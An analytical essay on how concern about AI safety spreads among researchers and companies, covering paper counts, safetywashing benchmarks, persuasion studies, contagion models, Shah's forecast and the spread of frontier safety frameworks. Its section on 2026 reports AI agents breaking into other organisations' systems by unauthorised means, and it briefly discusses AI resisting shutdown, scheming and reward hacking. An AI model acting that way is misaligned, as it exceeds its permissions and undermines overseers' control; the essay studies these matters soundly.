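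Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, argue for a broad view of AI safety. They searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research for AI papers with words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", added papers by following citations, and read the 2,783 candidates to narrow them to 383. They sorted these into eight groups by the kind of risk addressed. The largest group was about noisy or unusual data. The smallest, on undesirable behaviour, included the papers about superintelligence and AI systems that resist correction.

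"AI Safety for Everyone" concludes that AI safety continues the safety engineering developed for aircraft and medicines, and that it should not be defined by existential risk. That definition may exclude researchers who work on safety for other reasons, mislead the public about what the field does, and turn people who doubt the extinction arguments against safety measures in general. The paper does not oppose research on existential risk.

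The paper count is weaker support for this than it looks. A search for "robust" finds many papers about noisy data, and Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that they left out the online forums and most of the preprints where people discuss existential risk. Their search also ended in November 2023, just before the jump. The practical argument is better, because many surveyed researchers want more safety work but think people overstate the catastrophic risks.

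A broad definition of AI safety research may help recruit people, but it is a poor basis for measuring whether the leading labs' concern has spread. It includes work such as making road-sign recognition more robust, which engineers would have done even if nobody had ever worried about losing control of AI.

### How safety papers quadrupled and stayed near 2%

ETO, which looks far beyond the top conferences, estimated in *Still a drop in the bucket* that about 45,000 safety articles with English titles and abstracts came out between 2018 and 2023. Output grew by 312% over those years, but safety was still only about 2% of AI research.

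The main reason is that the rest of AI research was growing too. AI research as a whole more than doubled between 2017 and 2022, according to ETO's *The state of global AI research*. Five leading conferences grew even faster, from 1,206 papers in 2014 to 12,026 in 2024, as *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) reports. Over that decade, a topic at those conferences had to grow about tenfold to keep its share.

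If safety research quadruples while the whole field doubles, safety's share should double, but an average for the whole period can hide that change. Suppose researchers publish 100,000 AI papers in one year, 1,300 of them on safety, and 200,000 five years later, 5,200 of them on safety. The share rises from 1.3% to 2.6%, yet with steady growth the average for all six years is about 2%.

The broadest definition gives the lowest share because most AI research takes place outside the leading conferences, and much of it applies AI to other fields. Roughly 10% of English-language AI articles have a medical use, according to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*.

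ETO's newer figures, for 2019 to 2024, imply about 56,000 safety articles out of some 1.85 million on AI, or 3%. ETO has revised its underlying data since the earlier estimate, so the rise from 2% may not be real. Safety articles make up about 4.5% of the AI articles with an American author and 1.5% of those with a Chinese one, but China is catching up. Its safety articles grew by 365% over the period, compared with 119% for its AI articles overall. In the United States the figures were 66% and 35%. These figures exclude work published only in Chinese.

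### Who writes them

The three-conference count also included a full-text search of the safety papers for ties to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, including the leading labs. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had such a tie. In 2026, 150 of the 954 safety papers with available text (16%) had one. Papers with a tie increased thirtyfold, while papers without one rose from 4 to 804.

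Nine papers are too few to say much about 2019, and the team thinks it missed around a tenth of the ties. But the conclusion for 2026 would hold even if the search had found only half of the ties, because more than two thirds of the papers would still have none. Some of their authors may have learned the subject from a mentor at a safety organisation without mentioning it, but safety research is clearly no longer done only by a small group. Google DeepMind's researchers appear on 107 of the safety papers from all years, OpenAI's on 74 and Anthropic's on 51, so the three companies together account for at most a tenth of the papers.

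Under the broad definition, however, the ten companies with the most safety articles in ETO's *AI safety* include Microsoft, IBM, Tencent, Alibaba, Meta and the car-parts maker Bosch, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. Large companies publish a lot of articles, and those that sell cars or cloud services need their AI to be reliable, so Bosch's higher count doesn't mean it worries more about AI than Anthropic does.

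### The topics that spread and the ones that didn't

Both conference counts divide safety papers into topics. Interpretability means working out what happens inside a model, and red-teaming means attacking a model to find ways to make it misbehave. Control means preventing a model from doing damage even if it is trying to.

| Topic | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | Ten conferences, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|
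| Interpretability | 657 | 761 |
| Training models to behave as intended | 457 | 398 |
| Red-teaming | 286 | 422 |
| Overseeing systems too capable for people to check easily | 164 | 113 |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | 55 | 11 |
| Scheming and deception by models | 34 | 14 |
| Control | 9 | 2 |
| Biological risk | 3 | 1 |

In Silva and Oduro's count of papers at the main conferences, the first three topics make up 72% of safety papers. Dangerous capabilities, scheming, control and biological risk, the subjects closest to the leading labs' warnings about catastrophe, add up to 28 papers, or 1.3%.

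Counts of conference papers understate research on catastrophic risks, because much of it comes out as preprints, workshop papers, blog posts and company reports, which they leave out. Practical obstacles probably also limit this research. Testing whether a model could help someone make a pathogen requires biologists and a lot of caution, whereas a doctoral student can download an open-weight model, study its internals or attack it, and report a score. 94% of the safety papers rely on automated measurements. Still, the popular topics are all useful to people who have never worried about extinction, since a company wants its chatbot to follow instructions and resist attacks.

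### Two camps of authors

Roytburg and Miller studied whether safety and ethics researchers work together. They took 6,442 papers on the two subjects, linked people who had written a paper together, and left out anyone with only one paper. Among the remaining 4,564 authors, 83% of collaborations were between two safety researchers or two ethics researchers.

Roytburg and Miller also state in their abstract that 5% of papers supply more than 85% of the connections between the safety and ethics camps, but their detailed results are about authors, not papers. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88% of the shortest paths between the camps. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86%, so the network's dependence on a few prolific people has little to do with the division between the camps.

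Other signs also suggest that the divide is less stark than the 83% figure implies. About half of the authors had used terms from both fields in their papers. Five or fewer co-authorship links connect a safety researcher to an ethics researcher in 16.9% of cases. That is below the 21.5% expected by chance, but above the 15.0% for two ethics researchers.

Safety and ethics researchers write about different things. Silva and Oduro found that 78% of ethics abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 11% of safety abstracts. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none mentions Black communities. Silva and Oduro accept that part of this difference follows from the definition of safety, which leaves most work on social bias to ethics. They object to the definition because it treats harm to some people as a catastrophe and harm to others as mere bias. Safety papers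 overtook ethics papers in 2025, by 1,282 to 1,213, so the narrow meaning of "safety" is now more influential at these conferences.

### Does a safety paper show concern?

Someone can write a safety paper without being worried about AI. The subject may be fashionable, funding may be available for it, or the paper may be ordinary AI research labeled as safety.

Fashion probably explains a good part of the growth. Research on large language models grew by 886% between 2019 and 2024, by ETO's estimate, and both conference counts rose along with it. Under Silva and Oduro's rules, a paper on tricking an image classifier counts as reliability research, while one on tricking a chatbot counts as safety. A researcher who attacked image classifiers in 2020 and later moved on to chatbots would therefore now count as a safety researcher, even if her views hadn't changed. Papers about attacking, testing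 or constraining models rose from 18% of safety papers in 2020 to 60% in 2025, or from about 6 papers to about 770. Researchers also have a career incentive to work on safety, as the average safety article in ETO's earlier data had 28 citations and the average AI article had 16.

Safety philanthropy explains less. About 5% of the papers (120) acknowledge Open Philanthropy, by far the most frequently credited philanthropic funder on the three-conference team's list.

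Relabelling is harder to detect. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the term to mean presenting general improvements in AI as progress on safety, whether or not anyone means to mislead. Several of them work at the Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 extinction statement, so they are unlikely to be hostile to safety research. They examined benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models.

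The researchers took the scores of 26 chat models on twelve tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical questions. They put all the tests on the same scale, then calculated the weighted sum of scores that varied most across the models (the first principal component). This "capabilities score" captured 71% of the variation in the test results. They then ranked the models by capabilities score and by their results on each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means the more capable models tend to do worse on the safety benchmark.

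| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| GPQA | Hard science questions, used in research on oversight | 78% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating social groups alike in decisions | 33% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −50% |
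| Sycophancy | Not just telling users what they want to hear | −67% |

The average correlation between two ordinary capability tests is 67.5%, so the first four benchmarks behave like capability tests. A company could train a bigger model, see its TruthfulQA score go up, and announce that it had made AI safer. Around half of the benchmarks had high correlations, according to *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a summary of the work. Even Google DeepMind, a leading lab, reported results on part of a bias benchmark as a safety measure, although that part has a correlation of 77% and the benchmark's creators had included it only for comparison.

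This doesn't mean that half of all safety papers are relabelled capability work, because Ren and colleagues tested benchmarks rather than papers, and did so on models that are now old. A benchmark that mostly tracks ability across different models can still help compare two training methods on the same model. The correlations for sycophancy and MACHIAVELLI show that some safety problems do not go away as models improve, so work on them is hard to dismiss as capability research.

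The meaning of a safety label can change, though. In 2024 Ren and colleagues observed that scalable oversight (supervising systems that people can't fully check) had caught on at Google DeepMind and Anthropic but not much elsewhere, and that researchers were increasingly using the term for methods that make models better at mathematics. A model that sorts papers by their abstracts could easily classify some papers on those methods as safety research.

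## How concern passes from one researcher to another

Most of the recent safety papers at the leading machine-learning conferences come from people with no visible tie to a safety organisation, so they must have come to the subject some other way. They may have read an influential paper, talked to someone who was worried, followed a scientist they admire, gone through a fellowship, worked with people at a company, or watched an AI system go wrong. Small studies have tested reading and conversation directly, but the evidence for the other routes is mostly timing, plus some theory about how behaviour spreads.

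### Reading about it

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is the standard example of a paper that influenced the field. In Ought's 2020 contest, Shah cited its "fairly large effects" as a reason to think that concern can spread within a few years. His other example was research on fairness and bias, which quickly became mainstream, and he admitted that he would have liked more than two examples. It is also unclear whether "Concrete Problems" made researchers more concerned about safety or only interested them in the research problems it described.

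In a small experiment within Field's survey of 111 AI experts, each participant read one of four short texts, assigned at random, and rated their agreement with nine statements about AI risk before and after reading. Three of the texts were warnings: an excerpt on alignment by Stuart Russell, an essay by Bill Joy that is mostly about other technologies, and Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness", a vivid story about the near future. The fourth was a WIRED article on blocking malicious uses of AI, which mentions neither AGI nor extinction and served as a baseline.

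Participants' answers moved slightly towards concern, but by too little to rule out chance, and Aschenbrenner's dramatic text had about as much effect as the WIRED article. Participants found Russell's excerpt the most convincing, perhaps partly because he wrote a leading AI textbook. One participant dismissed a text as "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Field suggests that experts hold settled worldviews that a text does not easily shift. Field may be right, but the experiment was too small to show it. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text, so Field could easily have missed a moderate shift.

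### Talking about it

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each, choosing nearly all of them from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML. Gates presented two arguments: that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from switching them off. The researchers were split on both. Those who disagreed often said that normal development would solve the problem, that testing would catch it, or that nobody would design a system with such a goal.

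Five or six months later Gates wrote to 86 of them, and 82 replied. Of these, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. That is a lot for an hour's conversation, and the release of ChatGPT can't explain it, because that came after the follow-up. But the researchers were reporting on themselves to the person who had interviewed them, and there was no comparison group that had spent an hour talking about something else. Oddly, none of those who reported doing something new at work had said in the interview that they would be interested in alignment research.

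Concern about AI rose over a single evening at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that is among the most pessimistic groups in the field, spoke for 13 minutes about why advanced AI could kill everyone. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions after that. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 89 people answered the same questions before and after the event. Their median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change because people chose from seven wide ranges. The average rose by about 6 points, and 61% of the audience did not change their estimate.

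| Familiarity with the arguments beforehand | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The newcomers' estimates changed most, and the experts' average fell because of two people. All the groups had started the evening with similar estimates, and the newcomers ended it more worried than the experts, so they were not catching up with better-informed people. This fits poorly with Field's suggestion that scepticism comes from not knowing the research.

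The Harvard result is hard to apply to AI researchers. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and only 8 of the 89 were faculty or academic researchers. Soares was both the speaker and a co-author of the study. The second survey came right after the talk, when any pressure to agree with him would have been strongest. Still, the three studies fit the idea that a long conversation persuades people more than a short text does, especially people new to the subject.

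### Converts, fellowships and mentors

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most respected researchers in AI, came to share the safety community's concern in 2023. Their change of mind hardly shows up in surveys of researchers, which suggests that prestige alone does not spread concern. When Grace and colleagues ran their survey that October, five months after the two men signed the extinction statement, the median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was still 5%. Five months may be too short for an effect to appear. Famous converts may also make a subject respectable without making anyone more afraid. That would fit the jump in safety papers that Silva and Oduro found the following year, though ChatGPT explains the jump at least as well.

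Prestige may also make researchers more likely to engage with AI safety. A participant in Ought's contest pointed out that people keep asking prominent researchers what they think about AI safety, which gives them a reason to read up on it. Shah hadn't considered this and moved his forecast slightly earlier. In Gates's interviews, researchers at higher-ranked universities were more likely to accept the two arguments (a correlation of 0.37 among 67 people), so researchers near the top of the profession do seem to consider the arguments.

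Fellowships and mentors do more to help researchers work on alignment than to persuade them that it matters. Of the 55 researchers who discussed with Gates whether they would work on alignment, 13 were potentially interested. Almost all of the 13 said they would first need to learn more about it, or need a specific research question or some incentive. Others said they had different skills and priorities, or would want to see examples of the danger in current systems. Gates concluded that researchers mostly want to know whether there is an alignment project close to what they already do.

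A fellowship can provide such a project for a few months, along with a supervisor who knows which questions are worth asking and colleagues who don't find the subject strange. Field's survey came out of an AI safety fellowship in Cambridge, which also funded it. The effect of fellowships is harder to judge, because they select people who already want to do safety research, many of whom would have entered the field anyway.

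### Universities and companies

University researchers who write papers with people at the leading companies may pick up those companies' worries about safety along with their methods. If these collaborations were growing faster than the field, concern might spread with them. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, used a language model to sort about 127,000 AI preprints from 2021 to 2025 by where the authors worked. Joint papers by university and company researchers nearly tripled, from 2,528 to 7,441 a year, but the total number of preprints more than tripled, so the share that were joint papers fell.

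About a third of the papers had no clear affiliations. Maganur and Kejriwal checked a sample of these by hand and assigned the rest in the same proportions. After this correction, joint papers made up 27% of the total in 2021 and 28% in 2025, so collaboration grew only about as fast as total output.

They also compared the number of joint papers with the number expected if authors teamed up at random. Suppose 80% of authors work at universities and 20% at companies. A random team of five would then include both kinds about two thirds of the time (1 − 0.8⁵ − 0.2⁵ = 0.67). The actual share was usually between 23% and 37% of what their version of this calculation predicted, or between 33% and 47% after the correction. They see this as evidence of an institutional divide. But people in any field mostly write papers with colleagues at their own institution, so a figure far below 100% is to be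 expected, and the lack of a trend is more informative.

Two other counts disagree about the trend. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that the share of joint industry–academia papers at leading conferences rose until 2020 or 2021 and then fell, while *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) shows it rising in most areas of AI. All three counts cover AI research in general, so a paper written with Anthropic counts the same as one written with Adobe. A quarter of all papers is still a lot of contact, but if the share has hardly changed, contact with companies can't explain why the number of safety papers rose sharply in 2024.

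Researchers also encounter safety work at conferences. All but 63 of the 2,182 safety papers that Silva and Oduro counted appeared at mainstream conferences rather than at the three devoted to AI ethics. A researcher in computer vision or translation is therefore now quite likely to come across safety research without looking for it.

### Why one contact is often not enough

Suppose a department has ten researchers, each of whom would start working on safety if enough of the others did. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter used "threshold" to mean the number of others who must join in before a person will. At that number, the benefits of joining begin to exceed the costs for that person. If the ten thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, the first researcher starts alone, which is enough for the second, and the two of them are enough for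 the third. This continues until all ten are working on safety.

Now suppose that the researcher with a threshold of 1 is up for promotion and waits for two colleagues to go first instead of one. The thresholds are now 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The researcher with a threshold of 0 starts, but nobody is willing to be second, so the cascade stops. A survey would barely distinguish the two departments, since the average threshold is 4.5 in the first and 4.6 in the second. Yet a visitor would take the first for a centre of safety research and find only one person working on safety in the second.

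Granovetter's model shows why it is risky to predict researchers' behaviour from their average opinions, which are mostly what surveys provide. It also shows why the same event can move a whole department or no one. Suppose an alarming event lowers everyone's threshold by one. In the stuck department, two people now need only one colleague to join before them, and all ten end up joining. But if the other nine had each been waiting for three colleagues, they would now wait for two, and none of them would join.

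The basic model assumes that everyone can see everyone else. In practice, spread also depends on who knows whom and how much joining in demands of people. News travels well through distant acquaintances, because hearing it once is enough to pass it on. Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, argue that for some behaviour people want confirmation from several sources before they take it up. They may doubt that it is legitimate, or it may only be worth doing if others do it too. *The Theory of Complex Contagions* says that distant acquaintances then help less, because nobody nearby confirms the signal they send. Centola later tested the idea in an online experiment and found, as MIT News reported, that people need to hear a new idea several times before they change an ingrained habit.

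Ines, the hypothetical translation researcher, needed only one paper to learn about reward hacking, but one enthusiastic email from a friend at Google DeepMind is unlikely to make her switch her research to it. She is much more likely to switch if, within a year or so, the colleague next door has already switched, a new student asks to work on it, and her funder announces a programme for it.

Researchers who model networks disagree about how far this goes. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) reaches the opposite conclusion about distant contacts once the model includes some noise, so that a few people act before they reach their threshold. One such person in a new place may be enough to start a cluster there. Wan, Riedl and Lazer (2025), in *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off*, treat the matter as a balance between reach and reinforcement.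 For AI safety, the reinforcement view predicts that awareness will spread much further than practice. That is the case so far: most of Field's respondents knew something about the alignment problem, but few papers at the main conferences are about safety. (Of course, nobody thinks that every AI researcher should work on safety, so some gap would exist anyway.)

### The argument that the field will correct itself

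In 2019 Shah and Paul Christiano, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, were more hopeful. They thought persuasion would matter less because evidence would do more to convince researchers. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), Shah assumed that AI would improve gradually rather than in one leap, so systems would fail in small ways before they could fail in ways that kill everyone. He expected researchers to notice the small failures and fix their causes, since extinction would be as bad for the people building AI as for everyone else. He also expected any route to extinction to involve an AI system deceiving people, and he would be very surprised if nobody had caught an earlier system doing so.

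Shah estimated a roughly 90% chance that AI would not cause extinction by working against humans, even without further effort from longtermists, who prioritize protecting the far future. He said he would be much more pessimistic, putting the chance of disaster at perhaps 70%, if AI went from below human level to far above it within a week.

Shah cited fairness as a precedent. Someone noticed that AI systems were unfair, and "now there's just a ton of research into fairness". Companies kept using the systems in the meantime, which Shah thought was right because the benefits outweighed the harm. The precedent shows that researchers respond to a visible problem, but not that companies would stop using a system until it was fixed, which a problem that could kill everyone might require.

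In *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems*, Bergal (2019) summarises Christiano's view that nothing yet justified confident pessimism, and that people who weren't worried might become worried as AI approached human level. According to Shah's Alignment Newsletter, Christiano thought the case for AI risk was not yet very compelling and expected people to take it more seriously if someone made a better one, whereas MIRI's researchers thought it was already compelling. If they were right, the field had ignored a good argument and might well ignore the next one.

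Shah thought the crux was whether researchers would solve the problems or apply a "bandaid fix", patching the symptom, releasing the system again and hoping for the best. One reader of the Alignment Newsletter argued that they would apply the bandaid, because machine learning has a strong culture of applying random fixes until something seems to work. Shah didn't know why people's intuitions differed so much. He told AI Impacts that studies of how AI researchers deal with problems, or of how people handled earlier technologies, could change his mind.

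In the same series of interviews, Adam Gleave said that he would worry less if AI researchers spontaneously did more work on the relevant problems. The growth in safety papers since then suggests that they have, but the popular topics are the ones that also help to sell chatbots. Someone who expected superficial fixes would have predicted roughly this. Robin Hanson, also interviewed, worried about the "fans" of AI safety, who predict doom with more confidence than the researchers they follow. He argued that when doom fails to arrive, people will learn to disbelieve the whole subject.

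### Shah's forecast

A year later, in Ought's contest, Shah put dates on his expectation that the field would come round. He would apply his test to the 1,000 best-paid AI researchers in industry and the 1,000 most-cited in universities, by answering three questions about each:

1. Is this person's work related to AGI?
2. Does this person broadly understand the safety community's main concerns?
3. Does this person agree that at least one of the concerns is still unsolved, and that nobody should build superintelligent AGI until someone solves it?

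He wanted to predict when at least half of the people who got a yes on the first question would also get a yes on the other two. For the second, he would have looked for an understanding of reward hacking, instrumental convergence and why it is hard to teach a machine what people value.

Shah spent about half an hour on his first forecast. His median for roughly human-level AI was 20 years, and he expected a significant warning shot a few years before that. He expected the warning shot to make safety concerns prominent among influential researchers, though an excellent paper could also do this. The concerns would then spread through the rest of the field over one to ten years. His median for a majority of researchers sharing them was therefore also about 20 years, or around 2040.

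He gave a 25% chance that a majority would never form, made up of 10% for no significant warning shot before superintelligence and 15% for a warning shot that changed too few minds. Another 10% covered possibilities such as AI progress being so slow that none of this happens before 2100, bringing the total for "after 2100 or never" to 35%. He gave only a 0.1% chance that a majority already agreed.

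After reading the comments, he raised the 0.1% to 3% and the 35% to 40%. The first change was partly a correction, because he had meant to write 1% and now thought 0.1% "way too confident". Some participants who dealt with more AGI researchers than he did also believed that most of those researchers could already talk sensibly about reward hacking. He made the second change partly because a participant argued that some other global catastrophe might come first. Ought described the final forecast as more uncertain and slightly more optimistic overall, despite the higher chance of "never".

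One participant, apparently Ethan Perez, who won the prize for predicting Shah's final answer, objected that the best clue to whether researchers shared the safety concerns was whether they worked on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn rewards. Reinforcement learning researchers could see reward hacking in their own experiments. Researchers who trained language models, at that time mostly by having them predict text, had much less reason to think about it. Among the 100 most-cited language researchers, he recognised one who was probably sympathetic. Yet language models might turn out to be the route to AGI, in which case their builders would need to be convinced by demonstrations in language systems.

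Shah called this an important point and lowered his estimate of the chance of a majority in the next five to ten years. He didn't make the whole forecast later, because he expected people to tailor the safety arguments to whichever subfields proved relevant. Language models did become the basis of the leading systems, as Perez had thought they might, but developers now also train them with reinforcement learning, so the two groups have largely merged. Even in 2022, more than a third of the computational linguists in Michael and colleagues' survey thought an AI catastrophe plausible. Holding that view falls well short of meeting Shah's test, but the result makes it unlikely that almost nobody in the field sees the problem.

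There is fairly good evidence on Shah's first question, some on his second and almost none on his third. Publication records show who works on AGI-related systems, a group that now includes almost anyone who builds large language models. On the second question, Field found that most respondents were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence. This suggests that a majority would fail, though the respondents were not the profession's top researchers.

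The closest evidence on the third question is a survey that Sandle reported in November 2026, in which more than half of researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. But someone could favour that because of jobs or electricity use, without any view on superintelligence. A participant in the contest also noticed that the answer depends on what "build" means. The participant thought that almost no researcher would agree to stop basic research that might one day contribute to superintelligence, but that most would probably already agree that nobody should finish training such a system before the problems are solved. Shah meant finishing training. If the participant was right, the third question is fairly easy to pass and the main obstacle is understanding, as Shah himself thought.

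### Whether the break-ins of 2026 were the warning shot

Shah's timetable depends on a warning shot, which may have come in the summer of 2026. From July onwards, the public learned that AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had broken into other organisations' computer systems. These were visible failures, well short of catastrophe, in systems that run on language models, so they were the kind of demonstration needed to answer the objection about language researchers.

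Measuring the effect of the break-ins would require asking similar people the same questions before and after. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports a survey of national security professionals in the United States that closed before the break-ins. Of the respondents, 40% saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe with ten million or more deaths by 2050, and 33% expected AI to operate irretrievably beyond human control within ten years. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, the lead author, is sure that the break-ins would have changed the results and suggests using the survey as a baseline. But many respondents said they had already revised their predictions in the months before the survey, so a repeat survey that found more concern would not prove that the break-ins caused it.

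The best available comparison for AI researchers is a loose one between Grace's 2023 survey and Sandle's report. Support for slowing down was higher in the later one, as one would expect after a warning shot, but AI also improved enormously in the three years between them. *Pacing the Frontier* is even weaker evidence, because company employees signed it in July, before most of the incidents became public.

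How researchers interpret the break-ins may matter as much as how many of them are alarmed. A security engineer may conclude that somebody failed to isolate the test systems properly, and improve the isolation. A safety researcher may conclude that the agents pursued a task by means nobody had authorised, a problem that better isolation would contain but not fix. Both interpretations are reasonable, but the first leads naturally to the bandaid that Shah's critics predicted. Shah himself expected that the demonstrations that changed people's minds might have little to do with the real reasons for worry. Researchers could then come to agree that nobody should build superintelligence yet without understanding why, and they would still fail his second question.

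If the break-ins were the warning shot and concern takes one to ten years to spread, the majority Shah described would form between 2027 and 2036, somewhat earlier than he first expected. Papers begun after the disclosures will reach the main conferences in 2027 and provide the first test of whether the break-ins changed what researchers do.

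## How safety policies pass from one company to another

Safety frameworks are easier to track than beliefs as they spread from the leading labs to other developers, because anyone can check whether a company has published one. They can also spread faster, since a chief executive can publish one within weeks, whatever the staff think of it. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. At least thirteen companies now have one, and California requires one from the largest developers.

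### From one policy to twelve

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, came up with the idea for these safety frameworks in 2023. A framework is mostly a set of if-then promises. The company names abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as being able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. It promises to test for them at set times, and it lists the protections it must have in place if a model has them. If the protections aren't ready, it holds the model back. Promising early is meant to keep the company from making this decision under pressure, when the model is finished and a rival is about to release its own.

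OpenAI followed Anthropic in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024. Four days later, at an AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to publish such frameworks. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived in AGORA, committed each company to publish a framework for severe risks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The companies also agreed to set thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable, explain how they had chosen them, and in the extreme case not develop or deploy a model at all. Four more companies signed later.

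In August 2024, METR could find only three safety policies to compare. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of the companies that had kept their promise to publish one, had twelve by the middle of March 2025, a month after the Paris summit. It still had the same twelve in December 2025.

| Position in December 2025 | Signed in Seoul in May 2024 | Signed later |
|---|---|---|
| Had published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
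| Had published something narrower | IBM, Samsung | |
| Had not published one | Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu (now Z.ai) | 01.AI, Minimax |

IBM had summarised its existing AI governance, and Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on its devices. The six companies that had published nothing included all three Chinese signatories.

Mistral and Z.ai still had no public framework in June 2026, when researchers finished collecting evidence for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index covers only nine companies, so it doesn't show whether the other four had one. On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek became the thirteenth company to publish a framework, although it had never signed the Seoul pledge.

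The count of thirteen is a minimum, partly because a company can have a framework without publishing it. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers requires those with the most powerful models to write one and send it to the regulator. Mistral has signed the code, so it presumably has an unpublished framework.

### What the other companies copied

In METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the twelve policies are broken down into nine elements.

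| Element | Policies that have it | Policies that lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Protections when a model is released | 12 | |
| Oversight inside or outside the company | 12 | |
| A procedure for updating the policy | 12 | |
| Security against theft of the model | 11 | Naver |
| Thresholds for dangerous abilities | 9 | Naver, Cohere, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 | Magic, Cohere, Nvidia |
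| Set times for testing | 9 | Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Testing that tries to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |

The three leading labs' policies have all nine elements, and so do Meta's, Microsoft's and G42's. Amazon's has eight. The policies with the fewest are Naver's and Nvidia's, with five each, and Cohere's, with four.

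The elements that everyone copied are the easiest to adopt. Any company can promise to protect its models, put somebody in charge and revise the document from time to time, and most large companies would do these things anyway. Promises that could force a company to give up a product are rarer. Testing for a model's full abilities is the rarest element, perhaps because it is laborious and, when done well, produces bad news about the company's own model. Without it the thresholds mean little, since a company that tests half-heartedly will seldom find that its model has crossed one.

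Companies also seem to have adopted some of each other's wording. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "Critical Capability Levels", and Amazon calls its own "Critical Capability Thresholds". Anthropic's threshold for weapons of mass destruction concerns people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. OpenAI's concerns novices with "a basic relevant technical background", Microsoft's refers to a medium-skilled actor with a science education, and G42's describes someone with introductory biology. The four companies are unlikely to have chosen such similar descriptions independently.

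The concerns spread less evenly than the format. Eleven of the twelve policies cover chemical or biological weapons. Only about half cover AI that speeds up AI research, and about as many cover models that escape human control or act on their own. Cohere's framework covers malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code. Those are serious problems for a company that sells AI to businesses, but Anthropic invented this kind of policy to address catastrophic risks. The number of frameworks is therefore an unreliable measure of concern about catastrophe, because it includes Cohere's.

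A company's safety policy can keep absorbing ideas from other companies after it is first published. Meta's first framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Its replacement, from April 2026, also covers loss of control and lists two specific outcomes to guard against, according to the Future of Life Institute. Meta also promised to publish a description of how it intends its models to behave, including that they accept being shut down. This is a considerable change, at least in its written policies, from 2023, when Meta's chief AI scientist declined to sign the one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

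Anthropic has also kept revising the original policy. METR's *Published company policies* shows nine versions, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4, and five of them date from February 2026 or later. In version 3.0, Anthropic weakened its pause commitment. A company that copied the 2023 design is therefore using one that Anthropic has since replaced.

### Which explanation fits the dates

In "The Iron Cage Revisited" (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell described three ways that organisations in the same field become alike. The first is pressure from the law or from someone the organisation depends on, such as the bank that demanded safety tests from Larkspur, the invented company. The second is imitation, where organisations that don't know what to do copy others that seem successful or respectable. The third is professional training. People who studied the same things,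 read the same papers and move between the same employers bring the same ideas of good practice with them. DiMaggio and Powell accepted that the three often overlap in practice.

Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have published the first two frameworks without outside pressure, since no law required them to and they faced no deadline. Professional ties are a natural explanation, because the idea came from a small community of safety specialists, many of whom knew one another, and Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI. But OpenAI published its framework only three months after Anthropic, a close rival, and imitation would explain that timing just as well. Google DeepMind published its framework in the week of the Seoul summit, so governments may have had some influence on it.

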